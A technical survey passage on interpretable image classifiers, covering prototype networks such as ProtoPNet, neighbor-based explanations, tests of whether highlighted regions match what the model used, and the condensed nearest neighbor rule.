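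The risk is greatest when the bird is small, because the embedding averages over the whole picture. Suppose the bird fills 12 of the 49 latent patches and water the other 37. Suppose also that all patches of a given species share one vector, all patches of a given background share another, and these vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A photograph of a different species over the same water then has a cosine similarity of 0.90 to the query, while a photograph of the same species over grass has only 0.10. Training on species labels should make a network respond more strongly to birds than to water, but even if the bird vectors are three times as long as the background vectors, the similarities are 0.51 and 0.49, so the water still affects the similarity about as much as the bird does.

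Nguyen and colleagues note that a whole exemplar can confuse people because it doesn't show which parts the classifier used. *Alike Parts* (2026) addresses the same problem in tables of data, where a prototype shown with all its feature values is often hard to interpret. Its method scores how important each feature is for the new case and for the nearest prototype, then highlights the features that score high for both.

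Variety among the retrieved photographs also helps rule out incidental details. If one of the five showed species A on a lawn, facing right, water and pose could not explain why it ranked so high. But a program that returns the nearest images doesn't select for variety, and those images are likely to share the largest number of incidental details with the photograph being classified.

### Measuring which property a prototype responds to

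A patch cuts away most of the background and the pose, but it leaves open which visual property matters. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give the example of a prototype taken from a white pelican. It might respond to the white neck, the orange of the beak or the beak's shape. To find out, they changed one property of an image at a time and measured how far the prototype's similarity score fell:

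| Property | Change to the image |
|---|---|
| Contrast | Average every pixel with one uniform gray |
| Saturation | Average the image with its grayscale version |
| Hue | Shift the hue of every pixel |
| Shape | Warp the image along sine waves |
| Texture | Smooth away fine detail with a denoising filter |

They tuned the strength of each change so that all five moved the training images by the same average distance in the network's latent space. Otherwise, hue might look more important than shape only because the color change was more drastic.

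The local importance of a property is a prototype's similarity score on one original photograph minus its score at the same patch after that property is changed. Suppose prototype A1 of the invented bird scores 2.40 on the original photograph. If a hue change raises the squared distance from 0.10 to 0.30, the score falls to 1.47 and the importance of hue is 0.93. If warping raises the squared distance only to 0.15, the importance of shape is 0.36, so A1 responds more to hue than to shape on this photograph.

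The global importance of property $i$ for prototype $j$ is a weighted average over all training images $k$:

$$\phi^{i,j}_{\text{global}} = \frac{\sum_k g_{j,k}\,\phi^{i,j,k}_{\text{local}}}{\sum_k g_{j,k}},$$

where $g_{j,k}$ is the original similarity score. The weights matter because most photographs don't contain the part in question. Changing the hue of a photograph without a pelican's beak hardly alters the score of a beak prototype, and an unweighted average would make hue look unimportant for that reason alone.

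Nauta and colleagues applied the method to a ProtoPNet with 2,000 prototypes that classified 78.3% of the CUB test birds correctly. Saturation and contrast had modest effects throughout, but the importance of shape, texture and especially hue varied widely between prototypes. A person therefore could not interpret a given patch from a general rule about which features networks rely on.

Some intuitive readings of the patches were wrong. Hue was the dominant property of a patch showing webbed red feet, though a person might assume it was the webbing. The closest matches from other species had red feet without webs. Another patch shows a red eye, but its hue score was fairly low, and its closest matches from another species had dark eyes with dark and light stripes around them. Four pelican prototypes look much alike, but two responded mainly to hue, one to texture, and one to shape and contrast.

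A prototype can also match different photographs for different reasons. Shape was the most important property overall for one prototype, but some test photographs matched it because of hue, texture or contrast. A single overall description of the prototype would mislead a person about those photographs.

The changes made to the image overlap, since a filter that removes texture can also soften an outline. The steep similarity curve also inflates the importance scores of close matches. Comparing the hue and shape scores for the same prototype and photograph is therefore safer than comparing the hue scores of two prototypes.

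To check whether the global scores generalize, Nauta and colleagues computed them separately on training and test images. They reported no significant difference, but their p-values are far below one in 100,000, which would normally indicate one. With 2,000 prototypes, even a tiny difference could produce such values, so the scores may still be stable, but this test doesn't establish that. The examples of red feet and striped eyes are better evidence because anyone can look at the matching birds.

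### Several patches for one prototype

The balls that *This Looks Like Those* uses in place of single points can also narrow a prototype's meaning, because one ball can hold several training patches. The method, called ProtoConcepts, limits the score a patch can get inside a ball. For ProtoPNet, the similarity of a patch becomes

$$\min\left(\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon},\ \log\frac{r+1}{r+\varepsilon}\right),$$

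where $d$ is the distance from the patch to the center of the ball and $r$ is a learned number that sets the ball's size.

If A1 were the center of a ball with $r = 0.30$, the invented bird's patch at a squared distance of 0.10 would score 1.47 instead of 2.40. Any training patch within a squared distance of 0.30 would also score 1.47, so the program could display any of them without misrepresenting the prototype, but the model could no longer distinguish an excellent match from a good one.

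The method adds a penalty on large radii to the training losses, so that a ball doesn't contain patches with little in common. It also extends the cluster loss from the single nearest prototype of the right class to the nearest $k$. The ProtoPNet version uses $k = 10$, the number of prototypes each species has, so training pulls every prototype of a species toward every photograph of that species. After training, the program discards balls that contain no training patch.

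Accuracy on CUB hardly changed. ProtoPNet went from 80.1% to 80.7% with one base network (DenseNet-161) and stayed at 78.0% with another (ResNet-152). The initial radius mattered more, as tests with ProtoPool, a related model whose species share 202 prototypes, showed:

| Initial radius | Prototypes with at least one patch | Accuracy before discarding empty balls | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
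| 4.0 | 61 | 85.4% | 81.5% |
| 4.5 | 188 | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| 5.0 | 202 | 85.2% | 85.0% |

If the ball around each prototype is small, many prototypes have no patch inside it to illustrate them. Enlarging the balls gives every prototype a picture, but the patches inside may be too varied to suggest a common meaning, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't show when this happens.

For example, ProtoPNet's explanation for classifying a male ruby-throated hummingbird is a single patch that includes a red throat, and the obvious reading is "red throat". The patches in the corresponding ball suggest something broader: a gray head, a throat that may be red or gray, and a white breast. However, the two prototypes come from separately trained models, so the extra patches clarify the second prototype but don't prove that anyone misread the first. The new cluster loss may have made the second prototype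 broader, since every prototype also has to fit photographs of females, which lack the red throat.

A small experiment suggests that the extra patches carry information. For each of ten test images, participants saw the visual explanations for the model's two most probable species, without the probabilities, and chose which one they thought it had predicted. Participants shown ProtoConcepts explanations were right 62.1% of the time, compared with 51.5%, about chance, for those shown ProtoPNet explanations.

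Showing more patches narrows a prototype's meaning only if the patches differ. Ten red napes from the same species share a color, a texture and a curve, so a person who has seen all ten knows little more about which feature the prototype represents than after seeing the first. In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to showing multiple patches. They also object to importance scores, because a person who learns that color matters still doesn't know which color.

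Their own model scores color separately from shape and texture before classification. One branch receives a grayscale image and scores shape and texture together. The other receives the image shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels and scores each pixel by its color alone. The model multiplies the two scores at each location. If the head in an image scores 0.9 for shape and texture but 0.2 for color, its combined score is 0.18, and a person can see that color caused the low result.

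The separation lowers accuracy somewhat on birds, where Pach and colleagues report 81.5% against 84.3% for PIP-Net, but their model did better on cars, at 91.6% against 88.2%. The color branch added nothing on cars, as one would expect, since the same car model comes in many colors.

Shifting the hues in the bird photographs while preserving brightness lowered PIP-Net's accuracy from 83.9% to 53.0% and the two-branch model's from 81.9% to 71.7%. The grayscale branch alone stayed at 80.3% because its input hardly changed. PIP-Net's drop shows how heavily it depends on color, which a person cannot tell from its patches. The two-branch design resolves only part of the ambiguity, because the grayscale branch still mixes shape and texture.

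### What parts leave out

Cutting an image into parts discards their arrangement. If ProtoPNet finds a matching head, wing and tail, it adds up the same scores whether or not they belong to the same bird. This does little harm for many bird species, because a few field marks identify them, but it can do more harm with medical images.

*MedicalPatchNet* measures how much worse a classifier performs when it sees only parts of an image. Its model has no prototypes, which makes it a cleaner test of this effect. The model cuts a 512-by-512-pixel chest X-ray into 64 squares, scores each separately with the same network, and averages the scores. The comparison model applies the same type of network to the whole X-ray, and both were trained on 223,414 images. Performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen image with a finding above one without it. The patch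 model reached 0.907 across ten findings, and the whole-image model reached 0.908. Across all fourteen labels, they reached 0.902 and 0.911 respectively. The patch model did noticeably worse mainly on pneumonia, where larger patches helped.

So local evidence is enough to predict most of these labels, but may not be enough for a person to check them. Doctors judge an enlarged heart by its width relative to the chest, which a radiologist could not measure from squares an eighth as wide as the image. The patch model still did about as well as the whole-image model on that finding, presumably by using local clues such as the look of the heart's border.

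The study cites pulmonary congestion (fluid backing up in the lungs) as a diagnosis its design can't capture properly. Congestion often goes with an enlarged heart and infiltrates (cloudy areas) in both lungs. An average can add evidence from the heart to evidence from the lungs, but it can't represent the combination as stronger evidence than the sum. Severe infiltrates alone could produce the same total as moderate infiltrates with an enlarged heart. ProtoPNet's last layer has the same limitation because it also adds up separate scores. Its latent patches include some information from their surroundings, so it is less strictly local, but the displayed patch may not show the context that affected the score.

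*MedicalPatchNet* also reports training ProtoPNet and PIP-Net on the same X-rays. ProtoPNet performed close to chance, and PIP-Net made meaningful predictions for only a few labels. Both ran with default settings that their designers had chosen for other tasks, and an X-ray can have several labels, while a CUB photograph has one species. The result is a reason not to use these models unchanged, but only weak evidence against part-prototypes in medicine.

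Signs of disease also vary in size more than a bird's head does. According to the survey *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), the XProtoNet model handles this by estimating the area where a sign occurs and combining similarities across that area instead of taking the single best patch. A part can then be as large as the heart or as small as a nodule.

Recordings of brain activity raise the problem of arrangement more directly. Neurologists recognize the brief discharges that indicate epilepsy by the shape of a spike and how it spreads across the channels of an electroencephalogram (EEG). In *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs*, Tang, Donnelly and colleagues (2025) point out that two earlier prototype models compared one channel at a time, so they missed the spread. Their own model explains its output with a complete one-second recording of all 37 channels, plus a weight for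 each channel to show which channels the evidence came from.

A whole image shows a person how its parts are arranged, but the model may not have used that arrangement. The usual embedding is an average of the latent patches, so shuffling them would not change it. It can reflect arrangement only to the extent that each latent patch already encodes its surroundings. When a retrieved X-ray shows an enlarged heart and cloudy lungs, a doctor may notice the combination even if the similarity score came from something else.

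### Matching patches inside whole photographs

Nguyen and colleagues' classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, show whole training photographs with boxes around five matched patches on each. The photograph preserves the context, and the boxes show which regions contributed to the comparison.

EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr both need a way to select relevant patches, because matching sky to sky would repeat the mistake of the plain neighbor vote. They compare each patch of the query with the average embedding of the training photograph and give more importance to patches that resemble it. EMD-Corr uses these importance values as weights in its transport problem. CHM-Corr keeps only the patches above a threshold of 0.55, which Nguyen and colleagues chose on held-out training images. Neither method specifically detects birds, so background patches can still affect the match.

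The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | Neighbor vote | EMD-Corr | CHM-Corr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.13 | 74.77 | 74.93 | 74.40 |
| Artworks of ImageNet objects | 36.17 | 36.18 | 37.75 | 37.62 |
| Sketches of ImageNet objects | 24.09 | 24.72 | 25.36 | 25.61 |
| ImageNet with a misleading sticker | 55.04 | 59.30 | 59.43 | 59.86 |
| CUB, network trained on ImageNet | – | 54.72 | 60.29 | 53.65 |
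| CUB, network trained on iNaturalist | 85.83 | 85.46 | 84.98 | 83.27 |

Patch matching helped most on unusual images. On artworks, it accounted for nearly all of the gain over the ordinary network. On images with a sticker designed to make the network classify the image as a toaster, the plain neighbor vote produced most of the gain, and patch matching added at most 0.6 points.

The results on birds depend on the embedding. With the network trained on ImageNet, EMD-Corr beat the neighbor vote by 5.6 points, but CHM-Corr fell 1.1 points below it. With the iNaturalist network, both were less accurate than the vote. Patch matching seems to compensate for embeddings that mix the animal with its surroundings, so it has less to correct when the network already picks out the animal.

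Nguyen and colleagues also replaced the automatically chosen patches with patches at five body parts, such as the beak and tail, that people had marked on the CUB photographs. Accuracy fell from 83.27% to 81.54%, and with 15 marked points it reached only 82.27%. The automatic patches may include useful clues from the habitat, or the marked points may miss field marks between them. Some marked parts are also hidden in some photographs, which leaves fewer than five patches to compare.

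The five boxes explain only part of the decision. A photograph must first be among the query's 50 nearest by overall similarity, so if the correct species is missing from those 50, patch matching can't select it. Matched patches are also ambiguous. A box around two red napes shows where the resemblance is, but a person can't tell whether it lies in the color, the feathers or the curve. Even so, people who saw these boxes on bird photographs judged the classifier's answers more accurately than people who saw plain nearest neighbors.

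### Part-prototypes in a neighbor classifier

Ukai, Hirakawa and colleagues combine whole images and parts differently in *This Looks Like It Rather Than That*. Their method, ProtoKNN, extends ProtoPNet so that a neighbor classifier can use its prototypes. They argue that ProtoPNet's training is specific to linear classifiers, which makes it awkward to use when images of unknown classes appear. A linear last layer has one set of weights per known species, so a new species requires new weights. With a neighbor classifier, the new species can be added by storing labeled photographs of it for comparison.

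As Tang and colleagues summarize it, ProtoKNN classifies by nearest neighbors over the vector of prototype similarities. For the invented bird, this vector would list the scores for A1, A2, A3, B1, B2 and B3. Two made-up training photographs show how the comparison could work with ordinary Euclidean distance:

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Distance to the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
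| Query | 2.40 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 1.47 | 1.10 | 0.69 | – |
| Photograph of species A | 2.20 | 1.50 | 0.90 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Photograph of species B | 1.20 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 2.10 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.49 |

The photograph of species A is closer, mainly because it also matches A1 strongly. A program could show the whole photograph and name the prototypes on which it agrees with the query. Two photographs also count as similar when both lack the same part, but a list of visible matches would not show this. Prototypes learned on the old species may also not detect the mark that distinguishes a new one. Ukai and colleagues report results competitive with a state-of-the-art method on several datasets, so the change of classifier doesn't appear to reduce accuracy much.

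The EEG model of Tang and colleagues is trained as a ProtoPNet but classifies as a plain neighbor classifier. It learns its embedding using prototypes, each of them a whole recording, then discards them and compares each new recording with all 12,411 training recordings. Accuracy rose slightly, from 80.24% to 81.15%. The gain was larger in predicting what share of eight specialists would see a discharge, where $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the model explains) rose from 0.207 to 0.529.

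Five specialists also ranked possible matches for 100 recordings without knowing how each match had been chosen. They ranked the final model's match first 47.4% of the time and the learned-prototype model's match first 5.2% of the time, less often than a random recording with the same label (10.4%). A likely reason for the difference between the models is that discharges vary a lot, so a limited set of prototypes often contains nothing close to the new recording. The difference doesn't come from the choice between wholes and parts, since both models compare whole recordings.

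## Whether the highlighted region is the one the model used

ProtoPNet compares a latent patch with a prototype, and the program then works out which pixels to show for that patch. This second step, localization, can go wrong even when every similarity score is correct. When it does, a person who sees a box around a red nape will wrongly assume that the network compared the nape with the prototype.

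### From 49 scores to a box

To draw the box, the program enlarges a prototype's 7 by 7 score map by interpolation, which fills in smooth values between the 49 computed ones. The highest 5% of the enlarged values cover about 2,500 pixels, and the box is the smallest rectangle that contains them. If the map has one clear peak, the box is roughly 50 pixels wide. If the nape and the tail score almost equally, the box can stretch from one to the other, although only the higher score counts toward the class.

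The method assumes that a cell's position on the grid matches the part of the photograph that determined its score. Carmichael and colleagues object that it enlarges the grid in the same way for every network, whatever the network's layers do. They add that the smooth contours lead non-experts to believe that the program estimated the importance of each pixel, when it has only 49 scores, one per cell.

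### How far a latent patch reaches

The receptive field of a latent patch is the set of pixels that can affect its values. A 3 by 3 filter covers a pixel and its eight neighbors, so a cell depends on 3 by 3 pixels after one layer and 5 by 5 after two. Each pooling layer halves the grid's width and height, so every later filter reaches twice as far in pixels. In VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's older base networks, a patch in the middle of the last grid has a receptive field of 212 by 212 pixels, about 44 times the area of the 32 by 32 square the patch nominally corresponds to.

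The receptive fields of patches near the border extend past the edge of the photograph, so the average receptive field in VGG-16 covers 52.5% of the photograph. Carmichael and colleagues report 70.4% for VGG-19 and 100% for the ResNets and DenseNets in earlier prototype models. In those ResNets and DenseNets, any pixel can affect any latent patch.

Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Keep the Faith* that enlarging the map can highlight the wrong corner of the image. Their example is a two-layer network in which each layer's filter copies the value from the cell one step up and to the left. The input is a 3 by 3 image that is dark except for its top left pixel. The first layer moves the bright value to the center. The second layer shifts it again and halves the grid's resolution, so the bright value ends up in the bottom right cell of a 2 by 2 map. Enlarging that map highlights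 the bottom right of the image, which had no effect on the result. Trained networks are unlikely to shift everything in one direction, so the example shows only that enlargement isn't guaranteed to highlight the region the network used.

Projection removes the projection gap but not this error. After projection, prototype A1 of the invented bird exactly equals a latent patch of some training photograph. But if a branch 80 pixels from the nape affected that patch, a cut-out of the nape still omits something that helped produce the match.

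### A yellow square on every stop sign

Gautam, Höhne and colleagues (2021), in *This looks more like that*, tested whether ProtoPNet's pictures would reveal a clue they had planted. They added a yellow square, like a sticky note, to every stop sign in a training set of traffic signs. ProtoPNet learned to depend on the square, and recognized 100% of test stop signs with it but only 6.5% of those without it.

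None of the ten stop-sign prototypes clearly highlighted the square, but numbers 6 and 8 seemed to cover part of it. If the pictures were right, removing those two should have removed the model's dependence on the square:

| Stop signs in the test | Full model | Without prototypes 6 and 8 | After retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the square | 100% | 21.6% | 88.8% |
| Without the square | 6.5% | 38.2% | 38.2% |

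Retraining changed only the weights of the remaining prototypes, and the test sets differ only in the square. The final gap of 50.6 points therefore means that the other eight prototypes also responded to the square. This evidence doesn't depend on any other kind of heatmap.

Gautam and colleagues then proposed a replacement for enlargement, prototypical relevance propagation (PRP). It starts from a prototype's similarity score and assigns all of it to the winning cell of the 7 by 7 map. It divides that amount among the cell's channels, giving more to those that lie closer to the prototype, and passes it back through the network layer by layer. The basic rule is

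$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,R_j,$$

where $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$, $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ contributed to it, and $z_j$ is the sum of all such contributions. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a third with relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5.

In another model, trained with the square on half of the stop signs, ProtoPNet's pictures suggested that prototypes 4 and 9 were the ones responding to the square. Removing those two prototypes left accuracy on signs with the square at 100%. The PRP maps showed that all ten prototypes responded to the square to some degree, which fits the unchanged accuracy much better.

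### Deleting the highlighted pixels

If a map marks the pixels that produced a match, deleting those pixels should weaken the match. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification*, ran this test on ProtoPNet and on ProtoTree, which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. They compared enlargement with PRP and with SmoothGrad, which averages the score's sensitivity to each pixel over ten noisy copies of the photograph. For each method, they deleted the top-ranked pixels in small steps, up to 2% of the picture. On test photographs, the average share of the similarity score that remained, in percent, was:

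| Model (ResNet-50) | Images | Enlargement | SmoothGrad | PRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | Cropped CUB | 71.0 | 66.0 | 60.5 |
| ProtoPNet | Stanford Cars | 88.0 | 70.5 | 68.0 |
| ProtoTree | CUB | 95.0 | 82.0 | 65.0 |
| ProtoTree | Stanford Cars | 90.5 | 84.0 | 71.0 |

Enlargement did worst in every row. The difference was smallest on the cropped bird images, where the bird fills so much of the image that even a poor map tends to hit it.

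Poor localization can also make a sound model look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5% of its highlighted pixels lay on the bird. Enlarged maps classed 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes and 51.9% of its matches in test photographs as background, while PRP classed only 0.5% of each that way. Someone using the enlarged maps might have rejected the model for relying on the background when it mostly relied on the birds.

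With PRP, deleting less than 2% of the pixels cut the similarity of ProtoPNet's ResNet-50 prototypes to below a fifth of its original value, while the same drop in ProtoTree took about 7%. Xu-Darme and colleagues infer that ProtoTree's prototypes depend on larger regions, but the two similarity formulas may explain part of the difference. A prototype matches its source photograph perfectly, so its similarity starts at the maximum. ProtoPNet's logarithmic score falls to a fifth of that maximum at a squared distance of only about 0.19, where ProtoTree's score, $e^{-d^2}$, is still at 83%. The deletion test therefore works well for comparing maps of the same model but is less reliable for comparing models.

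Wolf and colleagues avoided the logarithm by measuring the distance itself. They also proposed another kind of map, based on Shapley values. A pixel's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that pixel joins a set of other visible pixels, with the rest blanked out:

$$\psi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|P|-|S|-1)!}{|P|!}\,\big(f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big).$$

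Here $P$ is the set of all pixels and $f(S)$ is the output, in this case the distance to the prototype, when only the pixels in $S$ are visible. The values of all pixels add up to the difference between the output for the full photograph and the output for a blank one. ProtoPNet's maps lack this property. Calculating the values exactly would require evaluating $f$ on every possible set of pixels, so Wolf and colleagues approximate them.

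They deleted the top-ranked pixels of each prototype's source photograph and added up the resulting increases in distance. On CUB, the Shapley maps scored 3.72 and ProtoPNet's maps scored 0.0004. On chest X-rays, the scores were 8.82 and 0.0014. Almost all of ProtoPNet's prototypes for the X-rays appeared to lie in the background, while the Shapley maps covered parts of the lungs.

There is good evidence against the enlarged box, but much less agreement on what should replace it. The better maps differ in how local they show a prototype to be. The Shapley maps for birds usually cover the head and body and much of the background, while Xu-Darme and colleagues' results suggest a small region. These results come from different networks, since Wolf and colleagues dropped the logarithm and limited the features to values between 0 and 1. Shapley values also average over many half-blank photographs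 unlike anything in training. PRP does not always beat enlargement either. In a test by Carmichael and colleagues, which adds pixels back to a random image in order of relevance, PRP did better with a shortened ResNet-18 but worse with a shortened ResNet-50.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered the photograph only outside the box. For each CUB test image, they took the highest-scoring prototype and drew its box using the top 10% of values. A search program then made 40 small changes to the pixels outside the box, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes could not lower it.

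| Model | Fall in the prototype's score | Change in the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 24.0% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 31.8% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 27.7% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 16.0% | 81.6% | 75.8% |

The change in the box is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that only one of them covers. For the invented bird, a fall of 23.7% would cut A1's score from 2.40 to 1.83 and species A's lead from 1.30 to 0.73, with no change to the nape in the picture.

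These changes are adversarial, so the table shows how much the surroundings can affect a score, not how much they do in an ordinary photograph. Still, the pattern fits the receptive-field explanation. ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0% with VGG-16 instead of a ResNet-34. Removing TesNet's special training losses made little difference, so its resistance seems to come from its similarity measure, which projects a patch onto the prototype's direction instead of taking a distance.

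### Repairs to convolutional networks

A network can learn to depend less on the surroundings. Sacha and colleagues trained ProtoPNet on photographs with random rectangles covered in gray or noise, and added a loss that penalizes any change in a prototype's score map when everything outside its region is blanked out. With both changes, the fall in the score shrank from 23.7% to 1.7%, while accuracy on unattacked images stayed practically the same, at 76.5%. Covering rectangles alone reduced the fall to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The added loss lengthens training by about 40%, and giving it too much weight can lower accuracy, which dropped to 72.4% for ProtoTree.

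Training of this kind makes outside influence small in tests but doesn't rule it out. PixPNet, the model of Carmichael and colleagues, does rule it out by limiting the receptive field. It cuts the base network off at an earlier layer and highlights a latent patch's whole receptive field, which the program calculates exactly from the architecture. Pixels outside the highlighted region then cannot have affected the score. A smaller region costs accuracy on uncropped CUB photographs:

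| Base network, cut after | Average receptive field | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% | 75.3% |
| VGG-19, fourth pooling layer | 22.8% | 77.1% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% |

With the smallest of these receptive fields, restoring the original similarity score took 13.0% of the pixels when they were added back in order of relevance, and 84.1% when they were added back in the order given by enlargement. Carmichael and colleagues describe PixPNet as the only model of its family that truly localizes to object parts, but this is hard to accept for every version. The most accurate version, at 81.8%, has a listed receptive field of 100% of the image, and even half the image would be too large to count as a part.

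A small region that accurately shows what the model used may still lie on the wrong part of the bird, as when a model predicts "red wing" from the head. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) examines a model that first predicts named attributes, such as wing color, and then the species. Its base network, BagNet-33, limits the input to each location to 33 by 33 pixels. On a strict test of whether an attribute's strongest response lay near the annotated part, the model scored 0.42 when its attribute labels described whole species and 0.48 when they described individual photographs.

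Recent models handle this problem differently. *ProtoMask* (2025) cuts the image into segments and gives the network each one as a separate view. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (2026) displays each prototype's receptive field and, for context, the training image it came from. *OPAL* (2026) still describes the image patch at the highest-scoring location as the "exact evidence" for a score, which is true of the latent patch but not necessarily of the pixels.

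### Prototype models built on vision transformers

A vision transformer divides a photograph into small squares and represents each by a vector, called a token. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of all the others. Each token's receptive field is therefore the whole photograph from the first layer on, so removing later layers doesn't shrink it.

Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, measured how much such models depend on this mixing. They ran each highlighted region through the network with the tokens of all other regions removed. On CUB, accuracy fell by 33 points for both PDiscoFormer and the model of *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), 40 for a transformer version of ProtoPNet, 48 for ProtoPFormer, and 82 for ProtoViT, which left ProtoViT almost at chance.

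Some of this loss may occur because the networks had never processed isolated fragments. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last blocks and the classifier on isolated regions, which recovered only some of the accuracy. They also painted over parts of photographs with the average color. Existing models still assigned a painted-over part 75% to 95% of its original evidence, which must have come from the rest of the picture.

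Their own model, IsoPartFormer, prevents this mixing. It divides the object into six parts without using part labels, and encodes each part from its own squares only. The contribution of part $k$ to the score of class $c$ is

$$z_c^{(k)} = s\,w_k\,\big(\cos(f_k, P_{ck}) - 1\big),$$

where $f_k$ is the part's embedding, $P_{ck}$ the class's prototype for that part, $w_k$ the part's share of the object's area, and $s$ a learned scale. A perfect match contributes 0 and anything less counts against the class. Evidence that needs two parts at once, such as a head color together with a wing pattern, enters through 15 further terms, one for each pair. The class score is exactly the sum of all these terms.

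After the same painting-over, the evidence IsoPartFormer assigned to a part was 3% of the original. The rank correlation between its terms and the effect of removing a part was 0.94, compared with at most 0.34 for the other models. Across 11 image collections, it was more accurate than the average interpretable model that mixes regions. This suggests that isolation need not make a model less accurate than its predecessors, but the main version uses a larger transformer than its competitors, so it is harder to judge how much isolation itself reduces accuracy.

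The step that divides the object into parts uses features computed from the whole photograph, so distant pixels can still affect where a part's boundary falls. The localization error is largely gone, but the projection gap remains because the prototypes are learned vectors, illustrated by the same part in training photographs.

### Heatmaps on retrieved cases

A plain retrieved case avoids the localization error because the network computes one embedding from the whole image and the program displays the whole image, without highlighting a region. Xu-Darme and colleagues left whole-image prototypes out of their study for this reason. However, a retrieved case gives less information. Wolf and colleagues note that nearest neighbors show what contributed to a prediction but not how the network transformed the image to reach it.

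Designers may want to add a heatmap to show why a photograph came up. When the embedding is an average of 49 latent patches $z_i$, the cosine similarity between the query's embedding $q$ and the training photograph's embedding $t$ splits exactly:

$$s = \frac{q \cdot t}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert} = \sum_{i=1}^{49} \frac{z_i \cdot t}{49\,\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}.$$

The similarity score is the exact sum of the shares from the query's 49 latent patches, but enlarging those shares into a heatmap repeats ProtoPNet's mistake. In a ResNet-50, the values in a patch over open water may depend partly on the bird beside it, and the heatmap would then attribute evidence from the bird to the water. The boxes that EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr draw around matched patches have the same weakness.

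The deletion test works here too. A program can blank out the highlighted region of the query photograph, embed the result and repeat the search. If the same training photographs come back with nearly the same similarities, the heatmap has probably marked the wrong pixels, or the rest of the picture is enough to produce the match.

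## How many examples the model and its reader need

A person can check a highlighted region for only one example at a time, so the number of examples matters too. "Number of examples" can mean how many the classifier stores, how many affect one prediction, or how many appear on screen, and these can differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Stored, used and shown

On the CUB birds, the neighbor vote stores all 5,994 training photographs. It uses 20 of them to classify a given bird, and a person sees at most five. Deleting any of the other 5,974 would not change that prediction.

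ProtoPNet stores 2,000 prototypes, ten for each species. Projection selects them from the 293,706 latent patches in the training set (5,994 images × 49 patches each), or about one patch in 147. The network compares each new bird image with all 2,000 prototypes, so they all affect the probabilities. The full scoring sheet of Chen and colleagues has ten lines per species, one for each prototype.

ProtoPNet therefore stores a third as many examples as the neighbor vote, uses a hundred times as many for one prediction, and has twice as many to show for the winning species. A smaller store doesn't make the explanation shorter. Conversely, if a classifier relies on the single nearest photograph, adding a million photographs to its collection might change which one a person sees, but the explanation would still contain only one.

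Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, argue that a person would have to analyze all 2,000 prototypes to understand one ProtoPNet prediction. This is true of a full explanation, because each probability depends on the total scores of all 200 species. Explaining only why species A scored higher than species B takes 20 prototypes, ten for each species, provided that last-layer training has reduced the cross-class weights to zero.

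### Keeping a subset of real cases

A neighbor classifier can shrink its collection by deleting photographs it can do without. Peter Hart proposed an early method of this kind, the condensed nearest neighbor rule, in 1968. Angiulli (2007), in *Fast Nearest Neighbor Condensation for Large Data Sets Classification*, describes its steps:

1. Put the first training example in a bin of kept examples and all the others in a second bin.
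2. Go through the second bin and classify each example by its nearest kept example. If the label is wrong, move the example to the kept bin.
3. Repeat the pass until a complete pass moves nothing.

The kept examples then classify the whole training set correctly, and each is still a real case that a program can show.

The result depends on the order in which the rule processes the examples. Suppose six birds lie on a line, with species A at positions 1, 2 and 3 and species B at 6, 7 and 8. The rule keeps the birds at 1 and 6 if it starts from the left, and those at 3 and 8 if it starts from the right. Either pair classifies all six birds correctly. In the full collection, a new bird at position 4 is closest to the A at 3, and the second pair gives the same answer. With the first pair, the nearest kept bird is the B at 6, so both the prediction and the precedent change.

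The savings can be large when the classes are cleanly separated. In an example by Angiulli, 9,000 points fill a square and a circle divides them into two classes. Hart's rule keeps 170 points, and Angiulli's version, which doesn't depend on the order in which points are processed, keeps 140. Most of the kept points lie near the circle, because those are the points a partial collection gets wrong. Photographs chosen this way can show where two species are easily confused, but they are poor examples of a typical member of either. The rule will also tend to keep mislabeled photographs, since their labels differ from those of their neighbors. For noisy data, Angiulli suggests combining such methods with a filter.

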